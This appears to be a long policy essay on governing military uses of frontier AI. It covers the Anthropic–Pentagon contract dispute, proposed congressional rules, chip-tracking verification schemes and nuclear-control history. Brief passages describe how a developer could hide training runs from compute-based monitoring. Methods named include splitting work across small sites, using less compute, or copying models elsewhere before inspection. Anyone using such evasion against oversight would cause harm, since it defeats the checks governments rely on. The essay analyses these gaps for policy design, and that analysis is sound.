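No similar chain applies to an American company that trains a frontier AI model. No treaty limits how powerful a model a country's companies may build, or requires governments to declare the models they have. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals mainly with human rights and does not cover national defence. If an American model helped someone do serious harm abroad, another country could argue that the United States had failed in due diligence. But the argument would be hard to win, because states have not agreed what careful regulation of AI requires.

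Domestic law is patchy too. The American government's review of new models is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess their risks and report serious incidents, but it exempts AI systems used only for military purposes. Government institutes in several countries test models, but no international body can inspect a developer as the OPCW can inspect the flame-retardant plant.

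*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2024 paper by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, proposes how to build most of the chain. A company would notify its government before any training run that used more than about 10^26 calculations, and would later have to make a structured case that the run was safe, as nuclear plant operators do for their plants. Large data centres would report how they use their chips. Auditors could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips without learning what the chips were computing, and a late response might mean that a chip was being used for a secret training run.

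An international AI agency would check that each country ran such a system properly. A separate agreement would allow only countries that passed to import the most advanced chips. This would give countries a reason to take part, since they can't train leading models without the chips. Governments would register each chip and track who held it. The paper argues that this is feasible because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

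Like the 30 tonnes of chemicals, the threshold of 10^26 calculations is a proxy for danger. It is useful because regulators can measure it in advance, while a model's abilities may become clear only after training. It could also fail in a similar way if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing, or spread the work over many small sites, because the system would miss those models. The paper acknowledges that its proposals would then make much less sense.

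A model is also easier to hide from inspectors than a plant. A company would struggle to remove a production line in the 120 hours before inspectors arrive, but it could copy a model elsewhere in far less time. Chips and power supplies are harder to hide, so inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could probably verify large training runs better than how people later use the models.

Politics is a more immediate obstacle. The proposal builds on reporting duties that the Biden administration imposed by executive order, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An American government that wanted an AI treaty would now have to create most of the domestic powers it needed to comply with it.

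### Who judges what is lawful

Arms treaties make a government responsible for what its companies do. The "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon wants in AI contracts raises the opposite problem, because it lets the government decide, at least at first, what the law allows.

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions in attack and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. States mostly judge their own compliance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out the review itself and doesn't have to publish it. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974. Its directive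 on autonomous weapons, which it revised in 2023 and can change again, also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Weapons reviews are hard to apply to AI models because, as the Indian news site The Wire notes, the same model can behave differently inside different software. A reviewer would have to examine the whole system, and do so again whenever the military connected the model to something new. The Wire also argues that reviews suit stable objects such as a missile's guidance system, while models change continually. This is less true of Claude Gov, which stays the same on government systems until Anthropic supplies a new version.

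The military may not treat a model as a weapon. Claude reportedly assisted the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. A model that summarises intelligence or suggests plans can influence who gets shot, even though it doesn't fire anything. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues warn in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that such tools have received much less international attention than autonomous weapons.

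A government can also be wrong about the law for a long time. From 2006 the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a broad reading of a counterterrorism statute, which a secret court had approved. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. For most of that time, in the government's view, a contract allowing any lawful use would have let it analyse those records with a supplier's software.

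Foreign governments have even less chance of correcting an American reading of the law. After Nicaragua won its case, it asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

### Whether a supplier can act as an outside check

Because a state judges so much for itself, a supplier's refusal might be useful. Dorsey and her co-authors point out that Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles the principle that humans should stay involved, one of the few that most governments share in the UN talks on such weapons. By early 2026 those talks had gone on for nearly a decade without producing binding rules. A supplier may also know better than the buyer how often its model makes mistakes, and an unreliable model could turn a lawful order into an unlawful attack.

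The Wire objects that company safety teams make choices about warfare without a democratic mandate, judicial review or treaty obligations. This is a good argument against letting a company decide what the law means. If Anthropic could overrule military lawyers on whether a strike was proportionate, it would hold a power that no legislature gave it, and its staff would usually know less about the strike than the lawyers.

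But Anthropic's two limits didn't depend on how the law was interpreted. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and Amodei wanted the surveillance limit partly to fill a gap in the law. A contract can forbid a lawful use, just as a lease can forbid pets. Whether the military should have to accept such terms is a separate question from who interprets the law.

Suppliers also can't avoid the law entirely. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers only states that help other states commit wrongful acts, so it doesn't reach AI developers, though The Wire suggests it might. Criminal law can reach suppliers, however. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq an ingredient of the mustard gas that Saddam Hussein's forces used. He had no mandate to interpret the law of war for Iraq, but he was still guilty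 because he knew what the chemical was for. A company that must refuse to assist obvious crimes has to judge for itself, to some extent, what is criminal.

In practice, suppliers are a weak check. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, so it might never have learned of a breach of its limits. Those limits also covered little, since the one on surveillance protected only Americans. Companies also change their policies. Dorsey and colleagues note that Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and that Anthropic loosened its own safety policy in the week of the Pentagon's deadline. When Anthropic kept its limits, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

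A check that outlasts any one supplier would have to come from law. The Wire proposes that governments publish summaries of their weapons reviews, with secrets removed, and set up expert boards that can examine the models and the records of their use. It also proposes that contracts require logs of which version of a model the military used and what the model did. Congress could impose all of this on the Pentagon without waiting for a treaty. Military lawyers would still make the first judgement of what is lawful, but someone outside the Pentagon would have the evidence to challenge it.

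## Whether elected governments or suppliers should decide military uses

Suppliers may do some good by refusing reckless uses of their products, but they are not elected. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, thinks that matters more than any contract term in the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon and its supporters have made the same argument.

### The democratic argument

American voters can replace the president who commands the armed forces and the members of Congress who fund them, but not the chief executive of an AI company. Luckey asked in a post quoted by Stratechery, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, called the company's position "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, so no company should dictate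 policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026) argued on the institute's behalf, in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, that control of military operations can't rest with a "private permission structure".

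Luckey also argues that the wording of a contract's limits has to be interpreted. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether a weapon is defensive when it protects an asset during an attack, or when it guards a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers the group's presence aggressive. A supplier that decides this is making a military decision, but if the government decides, the limit may not restrain it much. The worry is plausible, since Anthropic had suggested that officials could phone its leaders to request exceptions.

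The case for letting elected governments decide does not depend on the government being wise or the supplier being wrong. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, tests the argument with the politics reversed, imagining a president who takes office in 2029 and finds that xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic would want that president to be free to drop xAI.

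The argument about ambiguous words is weaker than the argument about elections, because the government's own rules are ambiguous too. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that leaves critical questions unanswered, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Careful drafting can also reduce ambiguity. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, defines "local defense" as defence of a specific area or a high-value physical asset for a specific period. That seems to cover Luckey's example of an asset under attack. Some cases would still be unclear, so a contract should specify who resolves them.

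### A seller's right to refuse

Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI action plan, grants that the Pentagon may reasonably ask for all lawful use, but he objects to what it did when Anthropic declined. In an EconTalk interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) posted, he said a government that tries to destroy a company for rejecting its terms is usurping private property. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the remedy was "to cancel the contract". Judge Lin made a similar point in a March ruling that The Daily Beast quotes, writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

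Ball also argues on commercial grounds that punishing an American company over its terms makes American companies look more like Chinese ones. When he worked in government, foreign officials sometimes told him that the United States was an unreliable partner. He would reply that they should think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which was far more stable than Washington. Chinese technology companies find it harder to win that trust, he said, because buyers regard them as assets of the Chinese military.

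The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", and Rozenshtein thinks that neither the government nor a company should be able to conscript the other. Thayer objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. The property argument is a good answer to Hegseth's threat to compel a sale, but AFPI's complaint is about what a company may do once it has agreed to sell.

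### Refusing a sale, limiting a use and withdrawing a product

A company that never sells to the army takes no part in the army's decisions, and elected leaders can usually buy from a competitor. The argument that elected governments should decide military uses applies to a refusal only if the company holds a key capability that nobody else can supply. Its refusal would then determine what the country can do, and a legislature might reasonably require it by law to sell at a fair price.

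Limits in a contract are a harder case, because officials who answer to an elected president consent to them by signing. Both the Biden and Trump administrations signed contracts containing Anthropic's limits. A later official who dislikes a limit can renegotiate it or let the contract end. Governments normally get out of agreements they regret this way, and it doesn't put the supplier in charge.

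The democratic argument does apply when a contract is so vague that the supplier has to interpret it during operations, or when the government can't realistically leave. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was vaguer than it looks. Ball explains that national security law often doesn't count analyzing commercially available data as surveillance. That analysis was what worried Anthropic, so the two parties could have agreed to the same wording and meant different things by it.

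Luckey's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's approach than to Anthropic's. In Ball's account, OpenAI relied on technical safeguards instead of contractual limits. Its model could check during use whether a request amounted to domestic mass surveillance and refuse it if so. This would apply the supplier's judgement to individual operations, which Anthropic's clauses could not do.

The democratic argument is strongest against a supplier that changes or withdraws a product already in use. Soldiers plan around their tools, and a company that switched one off during a battle would be interfering in a military action without public authority. Thayer argues that a vendor's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that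 government lawyers made a related point in July, saying AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not check them as it checks hardware.

This does not apply well to Anthropic, though, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not alter Claude Gov or switch it off after handing it over. The danger is greater with software that a supplier runs on its own computers. A contract can reduce it by requiring the supplier to keep a working version available until the military has a replacement. This would protect operations without forcing the supplier to drop its limits on use.

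### What ordinary defence suppliers restrict

Rozenshtein writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then say which missions it could fly. That is true, but ordinary suppliers restrict their customers in other ways. Many withhold the technical data that the armed forces need to repair their own equipment, so a unit may have to wait for the manufacturer to make repairs.

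Congress has been trying to loosen these restrictions. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its defence bill for 2027 would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and make contractors justify limits on technical data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on government auditors' recommendations about the data needed to maintain the F-35.

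Software licences create similar dependence. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, which uses it to analyse satellite images and drone footage. Tech Policy Press describes wider fears that contractors could shut off or restrict such systems for arbitrary reasons.

A repair restriction can ground an aircraft, so it may affect a war more than a clause about surveillance. But the manufacturer withholds the repair data to make money, not to control where the aircraft flies. Luckey can therefore fairly say that only a limit on purposes takes a political choice away from elected leaders. AFPI can't make that distinction as easily, because its argument about operational risk also covers repair data and licensed software. Congress has proposed dealing with those through new terms for contractors in general, which is a more measured response than blacklisting one of them.

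Ball makes a different comparison, arguing that the Pentagon was wrong to present its clause as normal because a missile contract does not state that the military may use the missile for all lawful purposes. Luckey's supporters could answer that missile contracts don't need the clause because missile makers don't try to choose targets. Neither precedent helps much with a general-purpose model, because the same model can review a procurement form and compile a file on a citizen.

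### When the law lags behind the technology

Allowing any lawful use may not leave the decision to elected representatives, even though it seems to. Ball gives the example of a weather app. Many users let the app track their location, and its maker sells the data. The government can buy this data and combine it with satellite images and web browsing records to learn a great deal about one person. Until recently, agencies could do this only for important targets because it took so much of an analyst's time, but advanced AI could in effect give an agency tens of millions of analysts.

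Anthropic made the same argument about bought data in its February 2026 statement, and added that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. Ben Thompson calls AI a "friction solvent" that removes safeguards which depended on surveillance being laborious.

This is a good reply to Michael, because a company that won't help with something Congress never considered isn't overruling Congress. But legislators have known for years that agencies buy this data, and their failure to ban it may be partly a choice. Thompson would rather have new laws and thinks letting an unelected executive fill the gaps in current law would lead to more despotism.

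The limit on autonomous weapons needs a separate justification. Anthropic accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but said current models were not reliable enough for them. This is more like a manufacturer's warning about a machine's maximum load than a view on foreign policy. The supplier may well be the best judge of reliability, but elected leaders should still decide how much risk to accept.

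### What the polls found

The democratic argument appeals to voters' authority, so their opinions are relevant. Four polls taken within about two weeks of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon included questions about suppliers' limits. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), for the technology think tank ITIF, came two days before the deadline. YouGov's poll for *The Economist* (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress (2026) followed in March.

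| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 25 February | 1,976 adults | 53% would let AI companies restrict use, 29% would require full military access |
| Demand Progress | 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | 53% say the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations |
| YouGov | 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | 44% would let companies restrict military use, 25% would let the military use AI tools as it wants |
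| Change Research | 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | 42% would let the company decide, 23% want a compromise, 17% would let the military use the technology regardless |

The results point the same way even though the questions were worded differently, which makes them more believable. But they don't reflect careful thought, since 56 percent of respondents in the February poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Party loyalty also strongly influenced the answers. YouGov found that Democrats favoured the companies by 64 to 10 percent, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24. Change Research found that military families sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 44 to 35 percent. One Republican respondent compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to eat right-handed.

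People can support a company's right to set limits without trusting companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted on AI decisions, 14 percent chose AI companies and 14 percent chose the military. The most trusted option was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22 percent, and 25 percent were not sure. In a separate survey of 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Morning Consult (2026) asked whether the military should adopt safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, without making respondents choose between company and government. Forty-three percent said the military definitely should, and 23 percent said it probably should.

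A poll result doesn't give a company the authority to make military policy, just as it doesn't give a president the authority to ignore a statute. But the polls make it hard to claim that the public wants the Pentagon to have unrestricted use of the technology.

### Why Congress should set the rules

Michael appealed to what Congress had passed, but Congress never required AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Hegseth imposed that requirement by memo. An order from one branch of government is a weak substitute for a law that both houses have debated. But the president has an electoral mandate too, so the lack of a law doesn't show that a supplier should prevail over the executive.

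Rozenshtein objects to letting a defence secretary and a chief executive decide military uses by haggling, an arrangement Lawfare calls "regulation by contract". He argues that only legislation can outlast both a change of supplier and a change of president. In a Lawfare podcast in March, he suggested that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on guidelines that the Pentagon could simply change.

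He would have Congress regulate both sides of the sale. It could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what suppliers must or must not build into their products. Daniel Castro, in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), also asks whether the executive, vendors or Congress should set the guardrails.

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the annual defence act for 2026, which contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. It must also develop a way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028, but Congress set no minimum standard of performance. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major, although some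 of the most powerful may have very few users.

Senators proposed firmer rules in 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills, including these four:

- **Elissa Slotkin's** would ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, from monitoring or targeting people in the United States, and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a human operator.
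- **Chris Coons and Jack Reed's** would require testing and certification, and would sort systems by how much human judgement they need.
- **Adam Schiff's** would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and require tests in settings with a realistic number of civilians.
- **Kirsten Gillibrand's** would require a very senior official to approve high-risk uses in writing, including AI that recommends targets. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, but in extraordinary circumstances the Pentagon could wait until 48 hours after deployment.

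On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that contains Slotkin's three bans without her waiver. Two of the bans largely match Anthropic's limits, so a committee of elected senators endorsed something close to what the Pentagon had called undemocratic. But the committee differed from Anthropic on lethal autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's contract ruled out for the time being. It largely supported them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

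The House committee approved its own bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. The House version is less strict on AI than the Senate's and mainly tells the Pentagon to update its directive and record failures. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

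Some people want a stronger check than notice to Congress. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This would stop a president from acting first and explaining later, but it would be slow, and models change every few months. In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, proposes a standing panel of industry, military, legal and civil society representatives. He thinks Anthropic's limits are inconsistent, because the company accepted AI support for the war in Iran and refused only the uses it had itself chosen to rule out. His panel would set binding standards, so it would need authority from Congress to avoid Luckey's charge against chief executives.

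Just Security points out that most tools for finding and recommending targets fall outside the bans in the proposed legislation. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and none of the bills specifies how much time a person needs to check a recommendation. Limits on these tools would still come mainly from the Pentagon's own policies and its contracts with suppliers.

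## How nuclear technology came under state control and partly left it

In 1946 Congress gave the US government a monopoly on making the material for nuclear weapons, and over the following decades it let companies take over most of the civilian side. People who want the government to control AI often cite this precedent, but private firms did more of the nuclear work than the comparison suggests.

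### Private firms in government plants

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), the federal government lacked the physics and manufacturing expertise the project needed, so the Army relied on universities for the physics and companies for the manufacturing. The project cost almost $2 billion, over 90 percent of it for building factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

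DuPont, a chemical company that had made explosives since 1802, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a government history, recounts how reluctantly it agreed. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who led the project, told its executives that the outcome of the war might depend on them. DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, even if every assumption turned out well. The company accepted in December, on these terms:

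- The government paid all the costs, plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders refused to take a profit.
- Any patents from the work went to the government.
- The government protected the company against losses and liabilities.
- DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and the Chicago laboratory that had done the research took a subordinate role.

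Union Carbide ran K-25, a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the lighter isotope that a bomb needs. K-25 turned uranium into a gas and pumped it thousands of times through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes through slightly faster. The engineers designed acres of barrier from a sample of less than two square inches, but then found they couldn't use that material in the main plant. The Y-12 National Security Complex (2012) quotes Groves's memoir, in which he credits Union Carbide with a large part in finding a barrier that worked. Chrysler made more than 3,500 of the tanks that held the barriers.

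Some companies refused to help. Ingersoll Rand withdrew from making K-25's pumps in early 1943, and two other manufacturers said nobody could make them. Groves went to Allis-Chalmers rather than force any of these companies, and it agreed to build a new factory before anyone had finished the design.

DuPont also left as soon as it could. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it did not relent when the Secretary of War pleaded with its president. General Electric took over Hanford the following year. When the government wanted DuPont back in 1950 to build new reactors in South Carolina, the company demanded full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the work. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont again charged one dollar. The company ran the plant until 1989.

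The government could let DuPont, its most important contractor, leave because it already owned the reactors, the plutonium and the patents. DuPont took only its staff and experience, which mattered but which General Electric could replace. Anthropic's position in 2026 is almost the reverse, since the company owns the model and the Pentagon only has permission to use it.

Contractors kept running the plants after the war, so even in the clearest case of state monopoly, the government has never operated the technology by itself. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, compared its contractors to an industrial company's branch offices. The commission set the objectives, had full access to information about the work and could impose whatever controls it saw fit, while the contractors managed the plants day to day. According to the Department of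 Energy, contractors have designed and produced every nuclear warhead in the American arsenal.

### The choice Congress made in 1946

The War Department wrote the first bill on how to manage atomic energy after the war, the May-Johnson bill. It would have given the government complete control over the development of atomic energy, with limited non-profit research, and possibly put the military in charge. Most Manhattan Project scientists opposed it. The Nuclear Museum recounts that a group in Chicago recruited the law professor Edward Levi, who objected to a bill that prescribed how scientists could best do research. Many scientists at Oak Ridge wanted to exchange information freely again, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex.

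Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb. In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put a civilian commission in charge. Groves thought it weak on security and objected to civilians holding the weapons, but Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The commission was even put in charge of producing weapons. Davis writes in *GOCO History in DOE* that Congress specifically did not want the Department of Defense to do it.

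Both bills assumed a government monopoly, and the debate was over whether soldiers or civilians should run it. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the commission the only lawful owner of plants that could produce fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium), except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission also owned all fissile material in the country, including any that a private laboratory made with its own money, and the Act barred Americans from taking part in producing it abroad.

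Congress went further in controlling knowledge. It revoked, with compensation, all patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and allowed no new ones. It also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons or fissile material, or on using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied regardless of who had discovered the information, so a physicist at a private university could in principle write something secret without having seen a government document. Passing on such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the act and its successor are the only American statutes to have set up a programme to restrict information.

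But the monopoly had gaps. Mines could stay in private hands, although owners needed a licence to transfer or export the ore they mined. The commission could also hire companies to run its plants. The Senate committee said it wanted to reconcile "Government monopoly of the production of fissionable material" with free enterprise, and to use the skill and experience of American industry.

The act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain, even though British scientists had worked on the bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952. Secrecy also failed to stop the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had already given the Soviets detailed designs, and they tested their first bomb in 1949.

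### How companies took back the civilian side

The 1946 act made private nuclear power practically impossible. It barred the commission from licensing any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product, except in research or in the government's own plants, and uranium reactors make plutonium as they run. By the early 1950s Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations, and the Eisenhower administration wanted American companies to build reactors too.

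The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under a federal licence. The government kept the weapons and enrichment plants. It also kept ownership of the fuel, which it leased to the companies. It could therefore inspect the reactors, revoke a licence or cut off the fuel supply, but it no longer had to pay for every reactor. Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued the licences.

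Permission alone didn't attract much investment. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause $7 billion of damage, and insurers would cover only about $60 million. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million per accident on top of the insurance and capped total compensation at $560 million. The public therefore carried most of the risk of a disaster in the private, licensed industry. Hanford had started on similar terms, with the government bearing the risks that DuPont wouldn't.

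In 1964 Congress let companies own nuclear fuel, and after a transition required them to. Electricity companies bought natural uranium and paid the government to enrich it. For the next three decades the government kept a monopoly on enrichment, the step that matters most for weapons, while private firms carried out most of the other steps.

The US government also sold its uranium enrichment business, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to private investors in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion. Congress had created USEC as a government company in 1992. USEC leased the old enrichment plants, which the government still owned.

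Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had opposed the sale of USEC because of a disarmament deal. The United States had agreed to buy uranium from Russia's dismantled warheads, diluted into reactor fuel, and USEC handled the purchases. Each shipment competed with USEC's own production, so a private USEC had a reason to buy less, whereas the United States wanted as much of the Russian uranium as possible out of circulation. USEC completed the purchases in 2013 after several disputes over price, but government ownership would have avoided most of the conflict of interest.

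USEC failed as a business. Its plants used the same method as K-25, which needs far more electricity than the centrifuges its European competitors used. It struggled to finance its own centrifuges, and demand for nuclear fuel fell after the Fukushima accident in Japan. USEC stopped enriching uranium at its last large plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, in 2013. It went into bankruptcy in March 2014 and came out six months later as Centrus Energy.

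This is a good argument against relying on the market to preserve a key capability held by one company. It is weaker evidence that state ownership works better, since the government had abandoned its own centrifuge programme in 1985 and sold investors a business with obsolete plants. Cold War stocks of enriched uranium also protected the weapons programme, giving the country decades to repair the damage.

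The repair has relied on public money. A Centrus subsidiary runs a small centrifuge plant in Ohio under a federal contract that pays its costs up to a ceiling, plus a fixed fee. An amendment in the files of the NRC (2025) cut the ceiling to about $108 million and the fee to $8.7 million. DuPont's contract took much the same form, but with a fee of one dollar. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million to General Matter, which leases the Paducah site, to produce fuel for new kinds of reactor.

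### Urenco's mixed ownership

Urenco, the European company that outcompeted USEC, has always been partly state-owned. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it under a treaty signed at Almelo in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German electricity companies share the rest. Urenco sells enrichment commercially, but a committee of the three governments supervises it and must agree before the company shares its technology or moves into a new country. The treaty forbids Urenco to make uranium for weapons.

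That restriction applies even to the United States, the world's strongest military power. Urenco, a foreign supplier, opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010, which became the country's only commercial enrichment plant after Paducah closed. American officials have long held that they can't use the plant's enriched uranium for military purposes, such as making the tritium gas that warheads need. The government has instead drawn on old stocks and planned another source.

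Centrifuge technology leaked despite treaty control. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco, copied centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for bombs. As a subcontractor, his employer was two steps removed from the governments that had signed the treaty. Mixed ownership settled who could decide on exports, but each firm in the supply chain still had to protect its own drawings.

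### International ownership instead of inspection

While Congress was debating domestic control, the Truman administration was deciding what to offer the rest of the world. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman wrote that he wanted a domestic law that would let the new commission carry out any international agreement at once. The act he signed provided that any later treaty would override it where the two conflicted.

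The American proposal began with the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who led the board of consultants that wrote it. The board included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto and General Electric, which had both worked on the nuclear programme.

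*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that an international agreement not to build bombs would fail if it relied on inspection alone. Each country would still own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and would try to stay ahead in case the others cheated. This "element of rivalry" would make inspection unworkable. Inspectors would have to prove that a lawful plant had an unlawful purpose, and they would know less about it than the engineers who ran it.

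*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed banning countries and their citizens from the dangerous activities and giving that work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would control raw materials, build and run production plants, and conduct research on explosives. Countries could keep other research and the safer power reactors, under the authority's licences. If an inspector found an enrichment plant under national control, that would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also know what to look for because it would be doing the work itself. Acheson's committee agreed, writing in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security.

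The authority would have taken ownership away from governments as well as companies. The plan relied on separating dangerous activities from safe ones, and the board was too optimistic about where the line lay. It hoped that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, but denaturing later proved much less reliable than the board had expected.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946. He disliked the idea of an international body owning mines, so he spoke of "managerial control or ownership". He also added swift punishment for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

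The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then negotiate controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was cheating. In December the UN's commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

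*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the plan attribute its failure to Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. That seems right, but a fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin already had a bomb programme and good intelligence about the American one, so he could expect to catch up and had little reason to stop.

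The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 replaced international ownership with a much weaker bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb but could keep their own civilian plants. One study in Hatz's review argues that this bargain became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

The treaty relied on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's board had rejected. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The board was therefore too pessimistic about what an imperfect system could achieve, although American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making fissile material also helped limit the spread. The board was right that inspection could fail against determined rivals. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared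 nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme.

### What made the monopoly workable

The US government found it easier to monopolise nuclear technology in 1946 because it had paid for the technology from the start, production depended on a scarce physical material, and there was almost no civilian market.

Because public money had paid for plants such as Hanford, the government already owned them and had no private shareholders to buy out. The 1946 act therefore mainly transferred plants and materials from one government agency to another, and its compensation clauses covered only the few patents and materials in private hands.

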